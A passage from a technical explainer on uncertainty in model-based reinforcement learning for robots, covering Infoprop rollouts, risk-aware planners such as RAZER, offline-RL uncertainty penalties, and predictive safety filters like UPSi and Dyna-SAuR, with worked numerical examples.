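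The braking-distance example shows how this works for a single number. The five members predicted 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and 0.8 m, each with a noise variance of 0.04 m².

1. Combine the members into one estimate of the real system. Its variance v is the reciprocal of the average of 1/σ², here 0.04 m². Its mean is the average of the members' means, with more weight on members that state a smaller variance, here 1.0 m.
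2. Calculate the variance d of the members' means around that combined mean, here 0.02 m². This is the channel noise.
3. Pick a member at random and draw a sample from its bell curve, as in TS1. Suppose the sample is 1.3 m.
4. Calculate K = v/(v + d), the share of the sample's variance that comes from the real system, here 2/3.
5. Move the sample towards the combined mean, keeping only the fraction K of its deviation. The result is 1.0 + (2/3) × 0.3 = 1.2 m.
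6. Draw the next state from a bell curve around that value with variance (1 − K)v, here 0.013 m².

Steps 4 to 6 are a Kalman update, the standard way to estimate a quantity from a noisy measurement. Over many rollouts, the variance of the resulting states is K²(v + d) + (1 − K)v = v. Infoprop's braking distances therefore have a variance of 0.04 m², compared with 0.06 m² for TS1.

Drawing directly from the combined bell curve in step 1 would give the same distribution. The extra steps are useful because the variance in step 6 measures how ambiguous the sample is. If the members agree perfectly, d is zero, K is 1, and the sample corresponds to exactly one outcome of the real system. The more they disagree, the less we can tell from the sample which real outcome it represents.

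Infoprop measures this ambiguity as an entropy in bits, after dividing the possible distances into small intervals. With intervals of 1 cm, the entropy in the braking example is about 5.6 bits. It would be 3.0 bits if the members' means had a variance of only 0.0004 m².

The software stops the rollout if a single step loses too much information or if the running total is too high. To set these limits, it calculates the loss for every recorded transition. The single-step limit is the 99th percentile of these losses, and the limit on the total is 100 times the 1st percentile. If the 1st percentile were 3.0 bits, the limit on the total would be 300 bits, and a rollout that lost 5.6 bits per step could run for 53 steps before exceeding it. If a state consists of several numbers, each number has its own limits, and the rollout stops when the loss for any number exceeds one of its limits.

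### Longer rollouts in simulation

Frauenknecht and colleagues illustrate the method with a one-dimensional random walk. They trained five networks with two hidden neurons each and simulated 1,000 rollouts of 100 steps. The TS1 rollouts soon spread much more widely than the real rollouts, while the Infoprop rollouts stayed close to the real ones.

Frauenknecht and colleagues then trained an ensemble on 120,000 steps of data from the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Over 20 steps, Infoprop's rollouts matched the real data substantially better than TS1's. In a second test, each method used its own stopping rule. MBPO's rollouts ran for 11 steps and spread widely, and the 2024 method's stopped after at most 10. Infoprop's ran for up to 100 steps and stayed consistent with the real data. When they also allowed the two older methods 100 steps, MBPO's rollouts spread very widely. The 2024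 method's rollouts were more consistent at first but not over the full length. These comparisons are plots of single state variables, so they show the improvement clearly but don't measure how well Infoprop predicts rare outcomes.

Policies trained on Infoprop rollouts performed as well as or better than those from the 2024 method on several tasks, and substantially better than those from MBPO. The rollouts were longer on every task except the ant, where they became shorter during training. On the humanoid, performance became unstable towards the end even though the rollouts still matched the environment. Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect that the part of the learner that estimates future reward had overfitted.

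An experiment on the hopper supports this explanation. A stricter single-step limit, at the 97th percentile, gave the cleanest data but unstable returns, while a looser one, at the 99.99th percentile, gave more stable learning. The strict limit also worked with layer normalisation, a common way to stabilise network training. More accurate rollouts therefore don't guarantee a better policy, which agrees with the 2024 result for strict thresholds.

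Infoprop assumes that, in the region where it uses the model, the members' predicted noise is at least as large as the real noise and the model's bias is negligible. Both assumptions looked reasonable in the random walk, where the rollouts were slightly wider than the real ones and had no substantial bias.

The second assumption is essentially that the model is mean-accurate for one step. If it fails, removing the members' disagreement also removes the evidence that their average might be wrong. Suppose the real drift in the earlier example is 0.02 m per step larger than the members' average, an error of one standard deviation. After 50 steps, the real robot is on average 1 m further along than Infoprop predicts. Its chance of being past the wall is 7.9%, compared with 0.23% in Infoprop's rollouts. The limit on lost information might stop the rollout before then, depending on the training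 data and the engineer's settings.

### Too wide and too narrow at once

In their 2026 paper on model uncertainty, Frauenknecht and colleagues say that trajectory sampling (specifically TS1, according to a footnote) significantly overestimates the system's randomness. But in the drift example, TS1 gives about a third of the correct variance. Both findings are right because they compare TS1 with different things.

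The spread of TS1 trajectories lies between the spread of repeated runs of the real robot and the spread of the engineer's belief about where the robot will end up. The real drift has a single value, so it shifts every run equally and adds nothing to the variance between runs. The engineer's belief is wider because it has to include every plausible drift. How close TS1 is to each depends on the noise.

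| Noise per step | Variance between real runs after 50 steps (m²) | TS1 (m²) | Engineer's belief (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 0.5 | 0.52 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 m | 0.005 | 0.025 | 1.005 |

In the bottom row, TS1's variance is five times that of the real runs but a fortieth of what the engineer's belief requires.

The relevant comparison depends on what the rollouts are for. Rollouts used as synthetic experience to train a policy should resemble the real system, and Infoprop is designed for this. If the goal is to estimate the risk of an untried plan, the spread also has to include ignorance of the dynamics, as it does in TS∞ with a good ensemble. An engineer who used Infoprop's narrow rollouts to estimate risk would be too confident.

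A rollout that stops early also gives no evidence about what would have happened next. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, which uses Infoprop to train a safety filter, stops a rollout when it has lost too much information but doesn't count this as a failure. That is reasonable for training, but an engineer who estimates risk by counting failures has to treat each truncated rollout as unknown after its last step, not as safe.

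### How many particles does a rare event need?

Even a perfect model gives a poor estimate of a small risk if the planner draws too few particles. If a plan has a 1% chance of a crash, the chance that at least one of 20 independent particles crashes is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. In the other 82% of cases, no particle crashes.

If n independent particles all survive, the engineer can be 95% confident that the predicted risk is below p, where (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small risks, p is roughly 3/n.

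| Particles, all without a failure | Upper limit on the predicted risk (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Using 3,000 particles for every candidate would multiply the planner's work by 150. Choosing among the candidates makes the problem worse. If 2,500 plans each have a 10% risk of crashing and their samples are independent, about 300 will show no crash in 20 particles by luck. It takes less computation to search with 20 particles and then test only the chosen plan with 3,000 new ones. The test needs new particles because the planner chose the plan partly for doing well on the old ones.

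The planner could also fit a bell curve to the 20 particles and calculate the risk from its tail. Suppose the true distribution is a bell curve and the true risk is 1%. The standard deviation of 20 particles is usually between 0.68 and 1.31 times the true value, so the calculated risk can range from 0.03% to 3.8%, even if the mean is exactly right. If the true distribution has another shape, the error can be larger.

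Extra particles also can't make up for having too few ensemble members. Suppose 1% of the dynamics that fit the data always lead to a crash and the rest never do. If five ensemble members are drawn at random from these dynamics, the chance that at least one leads to a crash is about 5%. In the other 95% of cases, TS∞ will simulate no crashes, whether it uses 3,000 particles or 3 million.

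## What should a planner do with the spread?

A planner that scores each plan by its average cost discards most of the information in the sampled trajectories. With B particles, the score of an action sequence is

C̄ = (1/B) Σ_b Σ_t c(s_t^b, a_t)

where s_t^b is the state of particle b at step t, and c is the cost of being in that state and taking that action. A plan that always costs 10 gets the same score as one that costs nothing nine times out of ten and 100 the tenth time.

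A rare failure may not affect the score at all, because a sample of 20 particles will often contain no failures.

### Three routes, seven rules

The robot that could pass a wall in 10 seconds or take a 14-second detour shows how much the scoring rule matters. The route past the wall has a 16% chance of a collision, and the penalty for a collision is equivalent to 20 seconds. The detour has almost no risk. Suppose there is also an unfamiliar corridor that takes 8 seconds. Four of the five ensemble members predict no collision there, and the fifth predicts that the robot will certainly collide.

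The members agree about the route past the wall, so all of its spread is aleatoric, with a standard deviation σ_a of 7.3 seconds. In the corridor, each member is certain but they disagree, so all of the spread is epistemic, with a standard deviation σ_e of 8 seconds. A planner could use these numbers in several ways:

- add a penalty for noise: C̄ + w_a σ_a
- add a penalty for ignorance: C̄ + w_e σ_e
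- subtract a bonus for ignorance, to encourage exploration: C̄ − w_e σ_e
- use the worst case, max_k C̄_k, where C̄_k is the average cost under member k
- average over only the worst outcomes
- minimise C̄ among the plans whose collision risk is at most δ, which is a chance constraint

The average over the worst outcomes is the conditional value at risk (CVaR). For a cost C that varies continuously, let q be the cost that only a fraction α of outcomes exceed. Then

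CVaR_α(C) = E[C | C ≥ q]

To estimate CVaR at level α, the software sorts the B particles by total cost and averages the worst αB. For example, the worst 20 of 100 trips past the wall are 16 collisions at 30 seconds each and 4 clean trips at 10 seconds each, so CVaR at 20% is 26 seconds.

The table gives each route's score in seconds, with both weights set to 1.

| Rule | Past the wall | Detour | Corridor | Choice |
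|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 13.2 | 14 | 12 | Corridor |
| Penalty for noise | 20.5 | 14 | 12 | Corridor |
| Penalty for ignorance | 13.2 | 14 | 20 | Past the wall |
| Bonus for ignorance | 13.2 | 14 | 4 | Corridor |
| Worst ensemble member | 13.2 | 14 | 28 | Past the wall |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 26 | 14 | 28 | Detour |
| Collision risk of at most 1% | 16% | 0% | 20% | Detour |

A planner that uses the plain average chooses the corridor, which has the highest collision risk of the three. With the worst-member rule, it avoids the corridor but takes the 16% risk at the wall, because the rule still averages over the noise within each member. CVaR and the chance constraint include both kinds of spread, but they depend on the tail of the distribution, where particles are scarce. With 20 particles, CVaR at 5% is the cost of the single worst particle.

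### RAZER

Vlastelica and colleagues' planner, first published in 2022 as RAZER, adds three terms to the average cost. Like PETS, it uses an ensemble of probabilistic networks with TS1 particles, and it searches by sampling new action sequences around the best ones found so far.

To estimate the noise at a given step, RAZER averages the variances that the networks predict for the particles:

V_a(t) = (1/B) Σ_b σ²(s_t^b, a_t)

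The networks output these variances directly, so the planner can detect a noisy region even if no particle happens to fail there.

Estimating ignorance takes extra work because TS1 particles switch between members. The software therefore also carries forward noise-free mean predictions and, at each step, compares what the members output for them:

V_e(t) = Var_k[μ_k] + Var_k[σ_k²]

The second term measures disagreement about the size of the noise. If two members predict the same mean but noise of 0.1 m and 0.5 m, the variance of the means is zero, but V_e is 0.0144. One weakness of the formula is that it adds a term in m² to one in m⁴, so switching from metres to centimetres would change the balance between them.

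The three added cost terms are

w_a Σ_t √V_a(t) − w_e Σ_t √V_e(t) + w_s Σ_t [P(s_t ∈ C) > δ]

The first term penalises noise. The second is a bonus for visiting states where the members disagree, and an engineer would switch it on to collect data. In the third term, the bracket equals 1 if the predicted probability of being in the forbidden region C exceeds δ, and 0 otherwise.

To calculate that probability, the software fits a bell curve to the particles' values for each number in the state. If C is a box, it multiplies the probabilities that the numbers lie within the box's sides. Both kinds of uncertainty affect the result, and Vlastelica and colleagues consider it neither necessary nor desirable to separate them here.

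The calculation is fast but has two problems. A single bell curve misrepresents particles that have split into two groups, and TS1 understates errors that persist through a rollout, such as an unknown drift.

### The bridge maze

Vlastelica and colleagues designed a simulated maze in which a cube must cross lava by one of three bridges. The upper bridge has walls and is the safest, but it is the longest. The lower bridge is shorter and has no walls. The middle bridge is the shortest, but strong sideways winds of random strength blow across it.

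They trained one model on data from all parts of the maze and used it with both planners. The planner that averages cost over particles reached the goal in 58% of 50 runs. Its particles sometimes predicted a chance of crossing the middle bridge, and it then attempted the crossing, usually without success. Adding the noise penalty raised the success rate to as much as 96%. Beyond a certain penalty weight, the cube moved so cautiously and slowly that it earned less reward.

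The 96% is the best result across several weights, so selection probably inflates it a little. But the gap is 19 runs out of 50, which is too large for selection to explain. Both planners used the same model, so the improvement came from the scoring rule.

Two other tasks support this conclusion more directly because the planner used noisy copies of the true simulator instead of a learned model. In one, a robot arm had to move a box across a table, and noise in the gripper could make it drop the box. The shortest path required lifting the box immediately. With the noise penalty, the arm instead slid the box along the table and lifted it only where the gripper was reliable. It dropped the box in fewer than 20% of runs even when the noise was considerable.

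The second was a four-legged robot that had to stand up and lean forward to reach two target points without entering the space around a fragile object. Random noise in its actions could make it lose its balance. By limiting the probability of a violation, RAZER almost always kept the robot out of the forbidden space, unlike the averaging planner, but its tracking was slightly less accurate. Averaging the cost was therefore unsafe even with a perfect model of the dynamics and the noise.

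### Limits and penalties for a running robot

The half-cheetah experiments used models learned from scratch. Random noise disturbed the robot whenever it ran faster than a set speed. The noise penalty made the planner more cautious and the robot faster overall, because without the penalty the planner mostly ignored the noise and kept accelerating until the robot lost stability.

Vlastelica and colleagues then added a virtual ceiling. Both planners had the same penalty for going above it, but RAZER rarely did so, while PETS did far more often.

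A likely reason is that averaging dilutes the penalty. Suppose the penalty for a violation is 1,000 and one particle in 20 violates the limit. The average penalty is then only 50, which a faster run might outweigh. RAZER adds the full 1,000 once the estimated probability exceeds δ, and its fitted bell curve can show a risk even when no particle touches the ceiling.

All four tasks were simulations, so the results don't show how the planner would cope with noise on real hardware.

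### Separate weights for noise and model bias

Depeweg and colleagues applied a similar idea to training a policy. Their risk criterion, from the same 2018 paper as the wet-chicken experiments, gives each source of uncertainty its own weight:

J = E[C] + Σ_t √(β² Var_W(E[c_t|W]) + γ² E_W(Var[c_t|W]))

Here c_t is the cost at step t, C is the total cost and W is the network's weights. The number β sets the penalty for ignorance and γ the penalty for noise. To estimate the two variances, the software draws several settings of W and simulates several rollouts with each, keeping W fixed throughout each rollout, as in TS∞.

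Model bias is the difference between the average cost of a policy in the model it was trained in and its average cost in the real system. If the real system is a random draw from the settings that are plausible under the model, the ignorance term, Var_W(E[c_t|W]), is the expected square of this difference at step t. Raising β therefore steers the policy towards states where the model should predict its cost accurately.

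This criterion measures spread in the cost, while RAZER measures spread in the state. If wind pushes a robot around in the middle of an empty floor, its position varies but its cost doesn't, so the criterion adds no penalty. RAZER penalizes the variation in position and may send the robot on a pointless detour. Vlastelica and colleagues defend their choice by assuming that noisy states are hard to control, and because a measure based on the state remains valid when the task changes. Measuring spread in the cost can also miss the risk of a crash, because if crashes are the only cost and no rollout crashes, the measured spread is zero.

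Depeweg and colleagues tested the criterion on two simulators. The data came from an existing controller that varied its actions little, so it left large parts of the state space unexplored.

On the "industrial benchmark", a simulator with properties of real industrial systems, a policy that ignored risk had high model bias and high real cost. Its predicted and real costs diverged after about 20 steps. With β = 4 and γ = 0, the two costs stayed close, and the real cost was lower than without a penalty. Higher values of β reduced the bias more but increased the average cost. Adding a noise penalty made performance worse.

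On a wind turbine simulator, policies with a strong noise penalty (γ = 7.5) gave the best trade-offs. Depeweg and colleagues explain that wind turbulence strongly affects the cost in noisy states. On the industrial benchmark, the best setting had a noise weight of zero, so a designer using one weight for both kinds of uncertainty could not have chosen it.

### Seeking ignorance and avoiding it

A planner should reward disagreement among the ensemble members when the goal is a better model, because data from the places where they disagree would improve the model most. When the robot has to finish a job safely, the planner should instead penalize that disagreement to keep the robot away from those places.

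In the bridge maze, the averaging planner, which had no exploration bonus, found one solution, over the lower bridge, and kept collecting data there, so the model learned little about the rest of the maze. With RAZER's bonus, the cube visited much more of the maze. The bonus has to exclude noise, or the cube would keep returning to the windy bridge, where more data would not make the outcome predictable.

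Kim and colleagues found direct evidence for this in a simulated off-road vehicle. They compared planners that chose where to drive to collect data, then tested the resulting models on a race track with sharp curves. The planner that sought disagreement alone gave the best results, which kept improving with more data. The model from the planner that sought total uncertainty improved at first but got worse after 100 rounds. They suggest that this planner kept collecting similar, uninformative driving data. A planner that looked only one step ahead for disagreement never gathered enough high-speed data to complete a lap.

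They resolve the conflict by pursuing the two goals at different times. During training, the planner minimises the task cost minus a bonus for disagreement. This training takes place on open ground, with human supervisors who take over before the vehicle gets into danger. After training, a penalty on total uncertainty U replaces the bonus. They compared four versions on rough terrain with large bumps.

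| Version | Added cost | Highest roll rate (rad/s) | Highest roll acceleration (rad/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | None | 2.46 | 30.67 |
| Proportional | 1,000 U | 2.06 | 33.97 |
| Hybrid | 1,000 U, plus 10,000 if U > 0.15 | 1.56 | 18.37 |
| Conservative | 10,000 if U > 0.02 | 1.60 | 22.23 |

The neutral version drove over the bumps and overturned. The version with the proportional penalty chose gentler ground in some places but still drove over the largest bump. The hybrid version slowed down and went around it. Its extra penalty for highly uncertain states is as large as the penalty for hitting the edge of the track.

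RAZER can instead combine the exploration bonus with the limit on violation probability, so that the robot explores only where the predicted risk is low. But the bonus attracts the robot to states where the model's predictions are most uncertain, and the limit relies on the same model. Vlastelica and colleagues warn that an agent might enter unsafe regions where the model underestimates the uncertainty. Human supervisors don't depend on the model, so Kim and colleagues' arrangement is safer where it is practical.

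A third option, used in *Beyond Conservatism* (2026), is to keep the deployed policy cautious about model errors and treat deciding where to explore for new data as a separate problem.

### Policies trained on fixed data

Sometimes the robot can't collect more data before it has to act. In offline reinforcement learning, the software trains a policy entirely on recorded transitions, so no real trial corrects the model's errors during training. MOPO, a method from 2020, handles this by subtracting a penalty from the reward at every step of a rollout:

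r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here u estimates the model's uncertainty and λ is a weight. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still gives this as the generic form and notes that u usually comes from ensemble disagreement.

The argument for the penalty starts from a single step. Let V(s′) be the return the policy would really earn from state s′. If the model predicts the wrong next states, the average of V over them differs from the average over the real next states by some error G(s, a). The difference between a policy's predicted and real returns is the sum of these errors along the rollout, discounted for later steps. If u is at least as large as the size of G everywhere, and λ has the right scale, then

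real return ≥ predicted return − λ × (total uncertainty along the rollout)

Suppose one policy has a predicted return of 100 and a total penalty of 30, and another has a predicted return of 80 and a penalty of 5. The guaranteed return is 70 for the first and 75 for the second, so training favors the second. The guarantee holds only if u is an upper bound. Ensemble disagreement is just an estimate, and the members can all make the same wrong prediction.

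MOReL, also from 2020, is stricter about uncertain states. It ends any rollout that enters one and applies a large penalty. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two approaches. Its analysis applies a penalty of βu inside a trusted region and the largest possible loss outside it, and the method stops rollouts at the boundary. This combination resembles the hybrid penalty that worked best for the off-road vehicle.

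A penalty can also keep a policy away from states that the model would have predicted well. *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an agent on a flat square. The recorded data cover only the area around the start, and the high rewards lie towards the upper right. A policy trained with MOPO never reached those rewards.

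Zhai and colleagues' method, ORPO, both rewards and penalises uncertainty. One policy receives a bonus for uncertainty and explores inside the model, which puts no hardware at risk. ORPO then replaces the bonuses in that policy's rollouts with penalties and uses the rollouts to train the final policy, which reached the high rewards. On standard benchmarks, they report a 30% improvement over methods that only penalise uncertainty, but the gains were uneven. Trained on data from random actions, ORPO scored 40.8 on the half-cheetah against MOPO's 20.7, but only 9.2 on the hopper against MOPO's 31.7.

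### How serious is model exploitation?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that a more accurate model doesn't completely solve the problem. It calls a model exploitable if the model ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the real system. If the policies can vary continuously, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly, or either the model or the real system gives every policy the same return. The proof covers systems with finitely many states and actions.

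Many of these reversals may be too small to matter, so the paper also derives a safe horizon. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the predicted and real distributions of the next state, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Then no pair of policies can be reversed by more than ε in both rankings as long as the effective horizon is at most

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]/2

If each reward counts γ times as much as the one before, the effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ). With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, H is 11 steps. Reducing δ to 0.0001 raises H to 101 steps, so a model 100 times more accurate allows a horizon only about nine times as long.

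In practice, the amount of exploitation varies widely. On the industrial benchmark, the policy clearly exploited the model when it ignored risk. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on one task, swinging up a two-link pendulum, over ten episodes for each of three training runs. The paper suggests that the short horizon and replanning at every step probably prevented the planner from exploiting the model. One task is little evidence, but the explanation agrees with the theory about horizons.

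### Penalising a rollout or stopping it

In their position paper of June 2026, Frauenknecht and colleagues start from an inequality of the same form as MOPO's:

real return ≥ predicted return − C

Here C depends on how wrong the model can be in the states where the software uses it, and on how long each rollout is. MOPO subtracts an estimate of this error from the reward. Frauenknecht and colleagues instead reduce C by stopping a rollout when the members' predictions differ too much or when too much error has accumulated, as in Infoprop. They leave the reward unchanged inside the trusted region, so the policy doesn't have to trade reward against uncertainty there. The region grows as the robot collects more data.

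They also argue against relying on short horizons, because a policy trained that way may make short-sighted decisions. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason for long rollouts. When a rollout ends, the software adds an estimate of all the reward that would have followed, which is often too high. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, the estimate counts for 95% of its value after 5 steps but 13% after 200. Long rollouts therefore rely less on this estimate and more on the rewards predicted by the model.

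Their method, NEUBAY, has no uncertainty penalty, but it also stops rollouts where the members disagree too much. It routinely simulates 64 to 512 steps. Versions with short horizons failed because they severely overestimated future reward. Across 33 data sets, NEUBAY performed about as well as the leading methods with penalties and set new records on seven.

Stopping a rollout at the edge of an unknown region does not by itself discourage the policy from entering it. NEUBAY still adds an estimate of future reward after the last step, while MOReL imposes a large penalty. If the region may contain a cliff, an optimistic estimate at its edge could encourage the policy to go there, which is a reason to use MOReL's penalty or a separate safety filter.

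### Do penalties cost too much?

Ni and colleagues object that a penalty on uncertainty can permanently prevent a policy from finding better actions. In their example, an agent chooses between two slot machines, and all the recorded data come from the first, which pays out half the time. The ensemble's uncertainty about the second is about ten times as large, so with a big enough penalty the agent always plays the first.

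Their alternative maximises the average return over all the models that fit the data, and lets the policy remember what has happened. The agent tries the unknown second machine, then settles on whichever machine seems better. Suppose it uses 10 of its 100 plays for this trial and then chooses correctly. If the second machine pays out 10% of the time, the agent gets 4 fewer payouts on average than if it had played only the first machine. If the second machine pays out 90% of the time, the agent plays it all 100 times and gets 40 more.

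The example is persuasive when a mistake does little harm and the agent can try again, but a robot that tests an unknown floor next to a drop may not get a second attempt. The benchmarks don't resolve the safety question either, because they measure average return instead of accidents.

*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the best degree of caution depends on the task. Policies trained to stay where the model was certain did better when the task was the same as in the data, while optimistic policies did better when the dynamics and rewards had changed. The paper therefore trains a pool of policies with different degrees of caution and learns which to use in each state. This avoids repeating the training for every degree of caution, but learning which policy to use still requires trials on the new task.

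Penalties don't always reduce performance. The half-cheetah ran faster with a noise penalty, and a penalty for ignorance lowered the real cost on the industrial benchmark. The objection is more convincing when the penalty weights are excessive, like those that slowed the cube in the bridge maze.

The weights also don't correspond to fixed probabilities. Suppose a robot's position has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 m at each step. To keep the risk of ending up beyond a wall at 1%, the planner must leave a clearance of 2.33 standard deviations of the accumulated noise, which is 0.74 m after 10 steps and 1.65 m after 50. RAZER's noise term adds up the standard deviations of the individual steps, giving 1 m and 5 m. To match the required clearance, its weight would have to be 0.74 for the 10-step plan and 0.33 for the 50-step plan.

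A weight tuned for one robot may not suit another, because the typical size of the disagreement depends on the task. To address this, *UNIQ* (2026) rescales the disagreement with conformal calibration, which sets the scale from errors on held-out data. It does this for estimates of future reward and doesn't use a dynamics model.

A limit δ on the probability of violation avoids this problem, because a designer can choose δ from a safety requirement and use the same value for every task. The limit is only as reliable as the predicted distribution, however. RAZER also implements it as a large penalty added to the cost, so if every candidate plan exceeds δ, the planner still executes the one with the lowest total cost.

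## Can safety limits be enforced with an uncertain model?

A planner with a limit on predicted risk may still execute a plan that exceeds the limit. A policy that is still learning can be more dangerous, because it tries unfamiliar actions to find out what they do. Engineers therefore often put a separate program, called a safety filter, between the policy or planner and the motors.

### How a safety filter works

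The filter receives a proposed action a and uses the dynamics model to look for a safe plan that begins with it. If it finds one, the motors execute a. If not, the filter finds the safe plan whose first action is closest to a and executes that action instead. A predictive safety filter does this with one optimisation at every step:

minimise ‖a − u₀‖² over all plans u₀, …, u_{N−1}
such that every predicted state lies in S and the last one lies in T

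S is the allowed region. The terminal set T contains states from which a known backup controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. The reward isn't part of these constraints, so a high reward can't outweigh a violation, as it can with a soft penalty.

The terminal set T makes up for the short horizon. Suppose a robot is 0.4 m from a wall and moving towards it at 1 m/s. It can brake at no more than 1 m/s², so it needs 0.5 m to stop and a collision is already unavoidable. A filter that looked only 0.3 seconds ahead would not detect the collision, because the robot covers at most 0.3 m in that time if it doesn't speed up. If T contains only states from which full braking stops the robot in time, the filter makes it brake while it has at least 0.5 m left.

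Enforcing safety limits with a model depends on its predicted states. A safety filter that checks only the average prediction can accept a 50% risk of a collision, just as a planner can.

### Constraint tightening

Control engineers account for prediction error by shrinking the allowed region, which is called constraint tightening. They require the nominal trajectory, the one predicted without noise, to stay inside the real limit by at least the largest error they expect.

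Suppose a robot moves along a line and must not pass the 2 m mark. At each step it moves by the commanded distance plus an unknown disturbance of at most 5 cm in either direction. After n steps, it can be up to 5n cm from its nominal position. The nominal position must therefore stay below 1.95 m after one step and below 1.50 m after ten. After 40 steps the limit is 0, which makes long plans impossible.

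Feedback keeps the margin small. If the robot measures its position and corrects half of its deviation at every step, the error never exceeds 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10 cm, and a limit of 1.90 m is enough for any horizon. But the corrections can take up to 5 cm of movement per step, so if the robot can move at most 30 cm per step, the nominal plan may use only 25 cm. The filter therefore has to tighten the limits on the actions as well.

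### UPSi, a filter for probabilistic ensembles

In the example, the engineer knew that the disturbance was at most 5 cm. A neural network comes with no such bound, and the bell curves of a probabilistic ensemble have no largest value. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) constructs a bound for a filter called UPSi. The filter widens its safety margin to account for noise and rejects plans on which the ensemble members disagree too much.

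UPSi measures disagreement with the same ratio as Infoprop, v/(v + d), where v is the noise variance and d is the variance of the members' means. It averages this ratio over the numbers in the state. A state and action belong to the "certain set" if the average is at least a threshold ξ, which was 0.9 for a pendulum and a drone and 0.7 for a cart balancing a pole. The five predicted stopping distances from the braking example give a ratio of 2/3, so the filter would reject that stop under either threshold. With a noise variance of 0.04 m², the standard deviation of the means can be at most 7 cm to meet a threshold of 0.9.

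This test is relative, so one weakness is that it allows more disagreement where the noise is larger. Another is that an average can hide one bad prediction. The drone's state has 12 numbers, and if eleven of them have a ratio of 1, the average is 0.92 even if the members disagree completely about the twelfth.

The noise determines the "tube", a series of ellipsoids around the nominal trajectory that should contain every state the real system can reach. For a state with a single number, the formula for the tube's radius reduces to

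r_{n+1} = |f| r_n + √ε σ + e

Here f is the factor by which the dynamics, including feedback, stretch or shrink a deviation in one step. The largest noise the filter allows for is √ε σ, where σ is the predicted standard deviation, and e bounds the error from treating nonlinear dynamics as linear within the tube. With f = 0.5, √ε σ = 5 cm and e = 0, the radius approaches 10 cm, as in the earlier example.

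The filter accepts a plan only if the whole tube stays in both the allowed region and the certain set and ends in the terminal set. The actions, including any feedback corrections, must also be within the motors' limits.

Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the tube contains every reachable state under these assumptions:

- The real noise is bounded.
- Within the certain set, the predicted noise is at least as large as the real noise.
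- Within the certain set, the model's bias is negligible.
- The dynamics are smooth, and the engineer knows how sharply they can curve.

A second proof shows that if the filter finds a safe plan at the start, it will always find one. The proof also assumes an initial controller that is safe near the starting states, a model that never gets worse with more data, and a tube that doesn't widen when the filter replans.

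UPSi makes the same assumptions about predicted noise and bias as Infoprop, so it also needs a model whose average one-step prediction is accurate. The tube omits any disagreement that the threshold permits. The earlier drift example passes the threshold with a ratio of 0.96, but after 10 steps the tube omits the 0.04 m² that the unknown drift contributes to the total variance of 0.14 m². Short horizons limit this omission, and UPSi used horizons of 9 to 15 steps.

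### UPSi in simulation

Frauenknecht and colleagues tested the tube alone by training an ensemble on 30,000 rollouts of the cart and pole, then simulating the true system 100,000 times. The trajectories stayed inside the predicted tube. They assumed that the bounds on noise and curvature were known.

In the main experiments, the filter ran while a policy learned to swing up a pendulum, move a cart without dropping its pole, or raise a drone without tilting it more than 10°. This version of the filter left out feedback and checked certainty only along the nominal trajectory. Its tube also added variances, as if the noise were independent, instead of adding worst cases. With f = 1, σ = 1 cm and ε = 9, the tube's radius after 15 steps is 12 cm instead of 45 cm. The paper acknowledges that these simplifications break the formal guarantees.

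The simplified filter still led to far fewer violations than XMPSC, a 2024 filter that also uses an ensemble but has no certainty constraint. The difference was clearest on the cart and the drone. Returns were about as high as without a filter. The paper shows these results only as curves over eight training runs, but it gives numbers for how often each filter failed to find a safe plan and how long UPSi took.

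| | Pendulum | Cart and pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps without a solution, UPSi | 0.04% | 0.75% | 0.42% |
| Steps without a solution, XMPSC | 0.56% | 7.15% | 0.65% |
| Computing time per step, UPSi | 0.04–0.10 s | 0.27–1.7 s | 10–26 s |

When UPSi finds no solution, it executes the next action from its last valid plan. If that plan runs out, the policy's own action goes to the motors unchecked. The computing times are a more immediate obstacle, since a real drone can't wait 10 seconds for each action.

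The margin also varied between tasks. The chosen values of ε put the edge of the tube 1.6 standard deviations from the nominal trajectory for the pendulum, 3.1 for the cart and 3.2 for the drone. For a bell curve and a single wall, this corresponds to a risk of about 6% per step for the pendulum and 0.1% or less for the others.

### Dyna-SAuR, a filter trained inside the model

UPSi solves an optimisation problem at every step. Dyna-SAuR, the method in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, does most of this computation in advance by training a network in the model's rollouts. When the robot is running, the network outputs a boundary between allowed and forbidden actions for the current state. If the policy proposes a forbidden action, the software replaces it with the nearest allowed one.

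The network describes the boundary with a vector u of length between 0 and 1. The direction of u points towards the allowed actions, and its length sets how many actions are forbidden. The allowed actions are those with w·a ≥ b, where

w = u/‖u‖ and b = (2‖u‖ − 1)‖w‖₁

and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in w. Suppose a robot has one action, from −1 for full braking to 1 for full throttle. If u = −0.75, then w = −1 and b = 0.5, so the robot must brake at half strength or more. If u = −0.1, it may do anything up to 80% throttle.

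During training, the network receives a reward of 1 for every step that is both safe and certain. A step counts as certain if its information loss, as measured by Infoprop, is below a limit. The rollout ends with a penalty of 1/(1 − γ) if the system fails or a single prediction is too uncertain. It also ends, but without this penalty, if only the accumulated information loss is too high. A small penalty on the length of u discourages unnecessary restrictions.

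The expected score Q also gives a lower limit on the average time to failure in the model:

log_γ[(1 − (1 − γ)Q)/2]

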